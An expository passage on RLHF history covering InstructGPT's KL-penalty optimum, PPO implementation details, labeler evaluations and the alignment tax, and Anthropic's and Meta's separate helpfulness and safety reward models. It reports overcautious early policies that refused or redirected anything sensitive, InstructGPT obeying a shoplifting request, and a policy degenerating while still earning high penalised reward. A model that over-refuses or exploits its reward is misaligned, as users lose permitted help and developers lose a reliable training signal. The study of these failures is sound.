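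Training InstructGPT took far less computing than pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second), while training the supervised model took 4.9 and InstructGPT's PPO training took 60. OpenAI argued from this that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since a model can't learn much that is new from a stage with under 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining.

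### The ideal solution

The best possible policy under a KL penalty, as described earlier, multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a compact derivation for a single prompt, without the pretraining term. The task is to choose a probability $\pi(y)$ for every response so as to maximise

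$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

while the probabilities sum to 1. To enforce that condition, add $\lambda\,(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1)$, where $\lambda$ is now a multiplier to be solved for. Then differentiate with respect to a single $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Everything except $r(y)$ and the log ratio is the same for every response, so $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \rho(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

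$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. (Direct preference optimization, a later method, turns this formula around to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

At the optimum, the score minus the penalty is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than another, shifting some probability toward the higher one would raise the total.

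This explains why the penalty reversed the order of A and B. B scores 0.2 higher, so at the optimum its log ratio exceeds A's by $0.2 / 0.02 = 10$. It actually exceeds A's by 20, so the policy has shifted too far toward B and the next updates favor A.

By the same arithmetic, a coefficient of 0.02 is weak. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.2 means that labelers would pick the higher-scoring response 55% of the time. But the ideal policy would multiply the starting model's odds of producing that response rather than the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. For a gap of 1, the factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A policy that reached this optimum would give nearly all its probability to the responses the reward model scored highest, unless the starting model gave those responses extremely low probability.

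InstructGPT almost certainly stopped far short of that. PPO and similar algorithms optimise approximations to this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and 4,000 updates is a short run. A network also can't set the probability of each response separately. The finished model's behavior therefore depends on the length of training as well as the coefficient. The coefficient still mattered in practice, since human ratings of the trained models were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

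Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that without the penalty the ideal policy would produce only the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward model were perfect. A user who asks for a story about a frog ten times presumably doesn't want the same story ten times. They propose treating the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and the scores as evidence that updates it, which gives the formula above. On this view, the method works because of the penalty, and calling it reinforcement learning only redescribes it. They concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing the coefficient.

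Their framing separates two ways training can fail. The target policy may be bad because the scores are wrong, or the target may be good but the algorithm may fail to reach it. More PPO training could help with the second failure but would make the first worse.

### Details that a replication found to matter

OpenAI didn't publish InstructGPT's training data, and its description of the method omits many small choices that determine whether PPO works. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) instead reproduced the earlier summarization experiment, because short summaries are easier to evaluate than answers to arbitrary instructions. They trained open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, ran each size with four random seeds, and documented more than 20 implementation details.

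A reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the number at the end-of-response token, so the others are meaningless. In one example, the reward model gave values between about −7 and −2 for most of a summary and 0.65 at the end token. If the policy reaches the length limit before ending its summary, there is no valid score, so Huang and colleagues assigned −1. This also teaches the policy to finish in time.

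Some common code also uses the end token to pad short examples. Training ignores padding, so it ignores the real end token as well. The model then never learns to produce that token and keeps writing.

Dropout also causes problems in PPO. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same text gets a slightly different probability each time. This distorts both the KL penalty and the probability ratio that PPO clips, which should be exactly 1 before the first update. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off everywhere.

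They also tested rescaling rewards within each batch to a standard spread. Models trained with rescaled rewards wrote shorter summaries, which won less often. Among summaries of the same length, the two versions did about equally well, so the lower win rate was mostly due to length.

GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries were longer, and the judge may have favored length, but PPO beat supervised fine-tuning at every summary length. These results are good evidence that PPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in OpenAI's summarization work wasn't specific to OpenAI's code or labelers, though the replication used OpenAI's comparisons and didn't test general instructions.

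In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs, the policy started joining words without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 preferred these runs' summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, but they still earned higher penalised rewards than the other runs of that size, so the optimiser was not at fault.

### What labelers preferred

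To evaluate InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank different models' responses to test prompts from customers. The labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

GPT-3 did worse partly because its prompts didn't tell it to follow instructions. The researchers therefore also tested it with a prefix containing a few worked examples before each prompt. Two of them spent an hour each trying prefixes, and they used the one with the highest average reward model score. Against GPT-3 with this prefix, the share of comparisons in which InstructGPT's output was preferred fell to 71%, so a well-chosen prompt closed a good part of the gap without any further training.

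The test prompts also favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier instruction-following models. But the results were similar on those they had written for GPT-3.

Labelers also answered specific questions about each response. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3 did, and it missed the task altogether less often. On closed tasks such as summarization, where a response should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

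The choice of prompts probably contributed a lot to InstructGPT's results. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

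These figures compare research models from 2022 with a baseline that was weak even then. Customers never used these exact research models. OpenAI says it trained the deployed versions on the same human feedback, using a "similar but slightly different" method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, reports that this method apparently wasn't technically RLHF. Experiments on the public models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 therefore don't test the PPO recipe, although people often assumed they did.

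### What imitation gave and what PPO added

A 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations is a better baseline than GPT-3 for judging the reward model, because InstructGPT also learned from demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time, so PPO improved on imitation alone.

The gain varies a lot by measure. The first two rows of this table come from OpenAI's announcement and combine all model sizes. The other rows come from the paper and cover the largest models. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the toxicity scores come from an automatic classifier.

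| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content on closed tasks | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| True and informative on TruthfulQA | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| Toxicity when told to be respectful | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Toxicity when told to be offensive | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The first row doesn't fit well with the usual account of InstructGPT. Imitation cut the rate of invented content from 41% to 8%, but the model trained with PPO had about twice that rate, at 17% (the paper gives 21%). Comparing InstructGPT only with GPT-3 hides this difference. The imitation model may have written less. In a separate test on toxic prompts, labelers rated its continuations the least toxic but also the least natural, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected very short or degenerate responses. Short answers leave less room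 for invention, but without a comparison at equal length it's hard to say how much of the difference this explains.

TruthfulQA gave the opposite result. The imitation model gave true answers 52% of the time, but only 27% of its answers were both true and informative, so about half of its true answers were uninformative. For InstructGPT, the figures were 71% and 69%. This gain depended on model size, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size.

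Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in appropriateness and all of the small reduction in toxicity when the prompt asks for respectful output. The increase in toxicity when the prompt asks for toxic output appears only in the models trained with PPO.

These results don't isolate the effect of PPO as an algorithm. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the comparisons about 33,000, so the PPO models benefited from much more human work. The imitation baseline had also trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while PPO started from the two-pass model described above, so the middle column doesn't show InstructGPT as it was before PPO. Most of the judges were the labelers whose rankings had trained the reward model. The 73% figure therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that adding comparisons and PPO to demonstrations produced responses these labelers liked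 better.

### Losses on public benchmarks

Training on customer prompts made the model worse at some other tasks, a cost that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". It worried that people would choose less aligned models if the aligned ones were less capable. The largest models scored as follows when each prompt included a few solved examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
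|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that need arithmetic or counting) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Training with PPO alone lowered performance by about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Mixing in pretraining updates reversed all of the SQuADv2 drop and most of the translation drop, and raised HellaSwag performance above GPT-3's. It hardly changed labelers' preferences.

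InstructGPT recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 in this setting, the demonstrations-only model 15.8, plain PPO 13.1 and InstructGPT 15.2. Most of the loss was already present in the demonstrations-only model, and it disappeared when the prompt included solved examples. This suggests that the model could still read the passages but had stopped giving the short answers that score well on the benchmark, such as "25 to 44" for a question about age groups.

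Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining updates by holding the policy closer to a model that could do these tasks. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term, used the original GPT-3 as the reference, and raised the KL coefficient as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. At that strength, the optimal policy multiplies a response's odds by only about 1.6 for a score advantage of 1, so the policy can learn little from the reward model.

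The difference is probably due to the text on which each term is computed. The KL penalty compares the policy with the supervised model only on responses to customer prompts. An update that improves a marketing email can also damage the weights used for translating French, and the penalty won't reflect that damage unless customers ask for translations. The pretraining term is computed on a broad sample of text, so it can correct damage that the penalty misses. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a pretraining coefficient of 20 or more was enough to reverse the declines on SQuADv2 and DROP, and 27.8 worked for all three model sizes.

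Mixing in eight pretraining examples per episode doubled the training time. With only four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. Even with eight, a run twice as long as usual started above GPT-3 on both benchmarks but ended slightly below it.

Later work suggests that the alignment tax, the drop in benchmark scores after RLHF, isn't fixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews studies in which RLHF lowered benchmark scores for models below about 10 billion parameters but raised them at 13 and 52 billion. InstructGPT's plain PPO model had 175 billion parameters and its scores still fell sharply, so size alone can't prevent the drop. Canale also cites evidence that the tax behaves like forgetting and shrinks when researchers average the weights of models from before and after RLHF. That fits the success of pretraining updates, which continue training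 the model on its original data.

### Remaining failures

InstructGPT often accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe the practice helps the brain leave its altered state, and it offered several other theories before saying that no hard evidence supported them. For the final evaluation, OpenAI instructed labelers that a response to such a question should refute the premise. But few training prompts contained false premises, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model had therefore never learned to handle them.

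InstructGPT also hedged too much, as in the answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin. The researchers suspected that this was because labelers preferred cautious answers. If so, the reward model scored hedging highly, and optimising the policy better against it would have produced more hedging. They thought that having people look for prompts that trigger these two faults, and labeling the results, could greatly reduce both.

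Performance also dropped when an instruction combined several constraints, such as listing 10 movies made in the 1930s and set in France, or required a summary in an exact number of sentences. In one published sample, the prompt was to give one positive and one negative trend from a news report on unemployment, each as a bullet point with a dash, a capital letter and a period. InstructGPT followed this format but got the positive trend wrong. It wrote that recent job gains had been greater than in prior months, but according to the report, the pace of gains had slowed. The labeler's demonstration for the same prompt also contained a mistake, giving 860,000 jobless claims instead of 866,000.

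The model followed some instructions that its training had barely covered. It answered questions about computer code, and it wrote a story in French about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. Given a similar request in Swedish, it wrote the story, but mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the behavior and didn't measure how often it occurred.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes InstructGPT's obedience, even to harmful instructions, as perhaps its greatest limitation. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave practical advice, while GPT-3 produced more questions of the same sort. When told to complete a sentence in "maximally biased and offensive language", the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.51, about twice the 0.26 for GPT-3 of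 the same size. The test deliberately included many toxic prompts, so both averages are higher than ordinary use would produce.

This was predictable because OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, and a single helpfulness score doesn't distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. OpenAI concluded that its models would have to refuse some instructions, and called doing so reliably an open research problem. Even a request for toxic text can be legitimate, for example when a developer wants to train a filter to block it.

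## Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, 2022 to 2023

When a user asks for bomb-making instructions, a labeler told to choose the more helpful response would pick the instructions over a refusal, while a labeler told to choose the safer one would pick the refusal. If a company trains a single reward model on one judgment of each kind, the votes split evenly, and the best fit under the Bradley-Terry model gives both responses the same score. The reward then doesn't push the policy toward either response.

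OpenAI had avoided the clash between helpfulness and safety by telling InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first, and the resulting model gave advice on shoplifting. Anthropic and Meta instead collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety. Anthropic trained one reward model on both kinds, while Meta trained two. A single model could still work, because the two kinds of comparison mostly involve different prompts. A network that recognises dangerous requests could learn to score refusals highly on those and full answers highly on everything else.

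### Anthropic's two datasets

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had labelers chat mostly with 52-billion-parameter language models. At each turn, the labeler chose one of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness data, labelers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior (red teaming) and chose the more harmful response, so the other response counted as the better one in training.

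The researchers mostly let labelers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but in their instructions they warned against rewarding made-up facts, such as an exact price for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, and advised that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Even the helpfulness data therefore contained some preference for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues chose labelers for the quality of their writing and didn't filter them by how often they agreed with anyone else. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers agreed with the labelers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. The researchers suspected that the 320 comparisons used to measure agreement were unusually hard, since the reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set.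 But some of the labels were clearly poor. Labelers often preferred responses with broken links, even though the researchers had instructed them to be suspicious of links.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance (50%) on the other. Those trained only on harmlessness data, for example, tended to score the less helpful of two responses higher. Presumably they had learned to score evasive responses above ones that engage with the request, which is usually wrong for ordinary questions.

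Siththaranjan and colleagues later ran a similar test on Anthropic's data and found a milder conflict. Their model trained only on harmlessness comparisons picked the more helpful response 49.5% of the time, about chance. They also counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response.

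| Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness | Harmful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The model trained on both kinds of data did worse on each test than the model trained for that test. It scored about 4 points lower on helpfulness. The gap on jailbreaks was much larger, probably because these prompts are written to make a harmful request look ordinary, and the combined model has to distinguish such requests from ordinary ones.

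Larger reward models seem to handle a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the loss for harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggested that a reward model trained on both kinds of data may in effect classify the request first and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models are better at this classification.

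For their main assistant, they therefore trained a single reward model on both kinds of data. The resulting policy was much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone. Labelers judging helpfulness still preferred the helpfulness-only policy, so the conflict remained.

### Why the safe policies refused too much

Many of the early policies Bai and colleagues trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A policy can get a high harmlessness score just by saying "I can't answer that," which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

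The data collection method made this worse. Labelers always chose the more harmful response, so each red-teaming conversation became more harmful as it went on. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few good responses to a harmful request after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised other teams to have labelers choose the better response instead. In early trials, however, some labelers had found it confusing to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke harm.

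Scoring harmlessness separately also left honesty as part of the helpfulness score. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the reward model picked the better response 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong on three examples. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one sounded well informed. The worst mistake was on a question about US presidential elections. The reward model strongly preferred an answer that said a candidate needs 250 of 270 electors (the real numbers are 270 of 538) to one that suggested a Google search. Researchers had written both responses by hand, so the responses differed from the model-generated text used to train the reward model.

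### Retraining on fresh comparisons

As a policy improves, it starts to produce responses better than any in the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they had labelers compare responses from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and then trained a new policy from scratch.

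| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Weekly retrained policies | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Accuracy fell as the responses got better, probably because two good responses are harder to tell apart.

The retrained policy had also benefited from more data and better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy using 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the original model and another using the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data can't explain this result, but differences between the labelers who supplied it could. The fresher comparisons came from later in the project, and Bai and colleagues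 thought the quality of their labelers had probably improved over time.

Labelers preferred the final policy's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers warned that this might not hold for real tasks.

Later that year, Anthropic separated the two goals again. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers trained assistants on human comparisons for helpfulness alone, then used AI feedback to make them harmless.

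### Meta's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta collected much more data for its Llama 2-Chat models. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the last. By their count, Anthropic's public datasets contained about 166,000.

Each labeler wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different versions of the model. This gave Meta only one pair per prompt, far fewer than OpenAI's rankings had given, but labelers could cover many more prompts for the same amount of reading. They also graded each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Anthropic had collected preference strengths too, but used them only to throw out the weakest preferences.

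Touvron and colleagues screened their labelers more strictly than Anthropic had. In one of four tests, candidates graded and ranked answers and passed only if they agreed with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions.

The labelers followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For helpfulness, they judged how well a response fulfilled the request and provided the information. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behavior, using tricks such as false premises, misspellings and role play, and chose the safer response. According to the guidelines, a good response first deals with any immediate danger, then explains the risks, and then adds further information if possible. The resulting data is close to what Bai and colleagues wished they had collected.

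In 18% of the safety comparisons, the chosen response was safe and the other was not. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. Touvron and colleagues left out every comparison in which a labeler preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer safer responses. The safety data therefore can't show how often labelers preferred the unsafe response.

### Two reward models from overlapping data

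Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. If a policy has learned that Apollo 11 landed in 1969 and the reward model hasn't, the reward model can't reliably score the right year above an invented one, and training may reward the invention. Touvron and colleagues gave this as a reason for their design but didn't measure its effect. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, so some mismatch in knowledge is tolerable.

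Each reward model also trained on some data of the other kind:

| Reward model | Main data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All of Meta's helpfulness comparisons | Equal parts sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets |
| Safety | All of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | Meta's and public helpfulness comparisons, making up 10% of the mix |

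The 10% of helpfulness data especially improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs of safe responses, which makes sense because two safe responses may differ mainly in how useful they are. The researchers kept the public datasets because they saw no harm from them and hoped that broader data would make the reward models harder to exploit. Like OpenAI, they trained for only one pass over the data to prevent overfitting.

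The safety model had an extra loss term that taught it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. With a score cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the term raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, but accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. The final safety model was much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones than at ranking two safe or two unsafe responses. It was right 94.3% of the time when only the chosen response was safe, 56.9% when both were safe, and 59.9% when both were unsafe.

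### The margin loss

The basic ranking loss, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, treats a strong preference and a weak one alike. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin $m$ that depends on the labeler's grade:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, the same as for a tie without a margin, and with a margin of 3 it is 2.13. To bring the loss back to 0.31, the gap has to grow to 2 points with a margin of 1 and to 4 points with a margin of 3. The margin therefore pushes scores further apart when the labeler saw a big difference.

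Touvron and colleagues tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness model:

| Labeler's grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
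| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains are small. The team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs. At that size, each average has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the overall gain of 0.5. Testing all three versions on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests. The improvement of 1.3 to 1.6 points on the clearest pairs is more convincing, though the large margin slightly hurt accuracy on near ties.

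The margin also split the scores into a high group and a low group, and the split was sharper with the large margin. To see why, suppose 90% of labelers prefer A to B, 10% prefer B, and all of them call their choice significantly better. Without a margin, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 2.2, which correctly predicts a 90% preference for A under the Bradley-Terry formula. With a margin of 1, the best gap is 3.1, which predicts 96%, and with a margin of 3 it is 5.1, which predicts 99%. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution and recommended more work on calibrating the scores.

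*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes this method because the margins are chosen by hand rather than derived from a model of how people assign grades. It proposes ordinal regression, a standard statistical method that learns its parameters for the grades from the data.

A simpler alternative is to multiply the loss by the strength of the preference. In the 90% example, this leaves the best gap at 2.2, because the weight applies equally to both sides. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the two methods on sample values. With a margin of 3, a pair that the model ranks correctly by 1 point has a loss of 2.13, the same as a pair it ranks incorrectly by 1 point with a margin of 1. The paper warns that such high losses on correct predictions could move the model away from them. On that pair alone, the loss only pushes the gap wider in the same direction, so any damage would have to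 come through model parameters that also affect other pairs. Multiplying the loss also reduces the influence of slight preferences, where labeling errors are more common. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version with weights of 1, 3 and 10.

Meta dropped the margin in its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew.

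### How accurate the models were

Touvron and colleagues tested both final reward models on both kinds of comparison:

| Test set | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
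| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained for this task, picked the better answer 58.6% of the time on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety.

Meta's helpfulness reward model averaged 63.2% accuracy on Meta's own test pairs, below the roughly 72% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's reward model on different pairs. Meta's pairs were probably harder, since the same helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. As Llama 2-Chat improved, labelers rated a growing share of pairs as negligibly different, so average accuracy could fall from batch to batch even if the reward model got no worse.

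When Meta stopped collecting data, more data and larger models were both still raising accuracy. Anthropic's results suggest that data matters more. In the formula Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness results, multiplying the number of comparisons by any factor raises accuracy about twice as much as multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor.

Touvron and colleagues argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. This is plausible for preventing bad answers, because a mistake on such a pair rewards a response that people clearly dislike, while confusing two nearly equal responses does the user little harm. Low accuracy on near ties is also partly due to the labels, since labelers had to choose even when unsure.

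The argument gets weaker as the policy improves. Once most of its responses to a prompt are about equally good, more of the training depends on distinctions that the reward model gets right only about 55% of the time. If the reward model's mistakes are random, they should largely average out over many updates. But if it consistently favors, for example, the longer of two equally good responses, the policy will learn to write longer ones. Touvron and colleagues didn't test how accuracy on each grade affects the finished policy. Meta's Llama 3 team later removed pairs with similar responses from the reward model's training data, which fits their view.

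### Were two models necessary?

In one example from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and the response lists the steps. The helpfulness model gave this response 0.98 and the safety model gave it 0.21. In another, a user wants to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the response refuses. The refusal scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. A single score would not show how helpfulness and safety differed in each response.

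The researchers thought that training on both goals might confuse a reward model, because it would have to recognise adversarial prompts as well as judge responses. As evidence, they noted that each of their models did best on its own test set. But the safety model trailed by 7 points on helpfulness, and by 16 on the pairs with the clearest difference, while the helpfulness model trailed by less than 2 points on safety. The training data could explain this imbalance, since only 10% of the safety model's data was about helpfulness, while the helpfulness model saw a larger share of safety comparisons. Still, the helpfulness model's strong results on both test sets are some evidence that one network can learn both goals.

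Touvron and colleagues didn't report the most direct test of whether two reward models work better than one, which would be to train a single model on all the comparisons and measure it on both test sets. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a 4-point loss from pooling, which supports using two models. But Anthropic's results suggest that the loss shrinks as reward models grow, and Meta's reward models were large.

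The case for asking labelers two separate questions is stronger. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labelers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to weigh both in one judgment. Separate questions seem to produce more consistent labels, regardless of how many models are trained on them. Separate labels also let developers change the balance between the two goals without collecting new comparisons. *Safe RLHF* uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trains the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm under a limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) applies the same approach to a newer dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also uses two models, but argues that *Safe RLHF* can't guarantee how likely the finished policy is to stay within the limit.

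Developers who use two reward models have to decide which score counts when the two conflict. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta used the safety score on prompts tagged as risky and on any response whose safety score was below 0.15. It used the helpfulness score otherwise.

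## How Llama 2-Chat was trained on the two scores, 2023

Like OpenAI, Meta first trained its pretrained models to reproduce human answers, using 27,540 prompts and answers written by its labelers. Touvron and colleagues checked 180 examples and found that the trained model's answers were often as good as the labelers' own, so they shifted effort from writing answers to comparing them. They then trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, against the helpfulness and safety scores. For the first four they used only rejection sampling, a simpler method than PPO, and for the fifth they ran PPO after rejection sampling.

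### Keeping the best of several responses

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the current chat model writes K responses to each prompt. The best reward model available at the time scores them, and the chat model trains on the top-scoring response as if a labeler had written it. If four poems score 0.31, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.66, the chat model trains only on the second.

The possible gain is the gap between the best score and the median. Touvron and colleagues plotted this gap for up to 100 samples per prompt, and the maximum kept rising with more samples while the median stayed flat. They don't say how many samples per prompt they used in training. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of 10 samples would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the median and the best of 100 about 2.5, so one more standard deviation would take ten times as many samples.

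Rejection sampling works better with varied samples, and a higher *temperature* adds variety by giving unlikely tokens a better chance. The best temperature changed as training went on, so the team had to keep readjusting it. For a model that had been through RLHF, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when choosing among 10 to 100 samples. RLHF also made the answers to factual questions nearly identical, even at high temperatures, and rejection sampling can't do much if every sample contains the same mistake. Answers to creative prompts stayed more diverse.

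Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. The smaller models trained on its responses and so gained some of its abilities.

Touvron and colleagues compare rejection sampling and PPO by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it samples K responses to each prompt, while PPO samples one. PPO has more depth because it updates the policy after each batch and samples the next responses from the updated policy, while rejection sampling draws all the responses in a round from the same model. Repeating the rounds adds depth to rejection sampling, so the two algorithms differed less in practice than this comparison suggests.

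PPO also uses more of the information in the scores. It lowers the probability of responses that did worse than expected, while rejection sampling discards them. If all K responses are bad, rejection sampling still trains the model on the least bad one. But it needs no value network or clipping, and its training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For Llama 3, Meta kept rejection sampling and replaced PPO with direct preference optimization. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that the team avoided more complex reinforcement learning algorithms because they tend to be less stable and harder to scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in RLHF, with no standard implementation.

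### Losing and recovering rhyme

At first, each version of Llama 2-Chat was trained only on samples from the previous version, so RLHF-V3 used only samples from RLHF-V2. The models kept improving overall, but RLHF-V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems.

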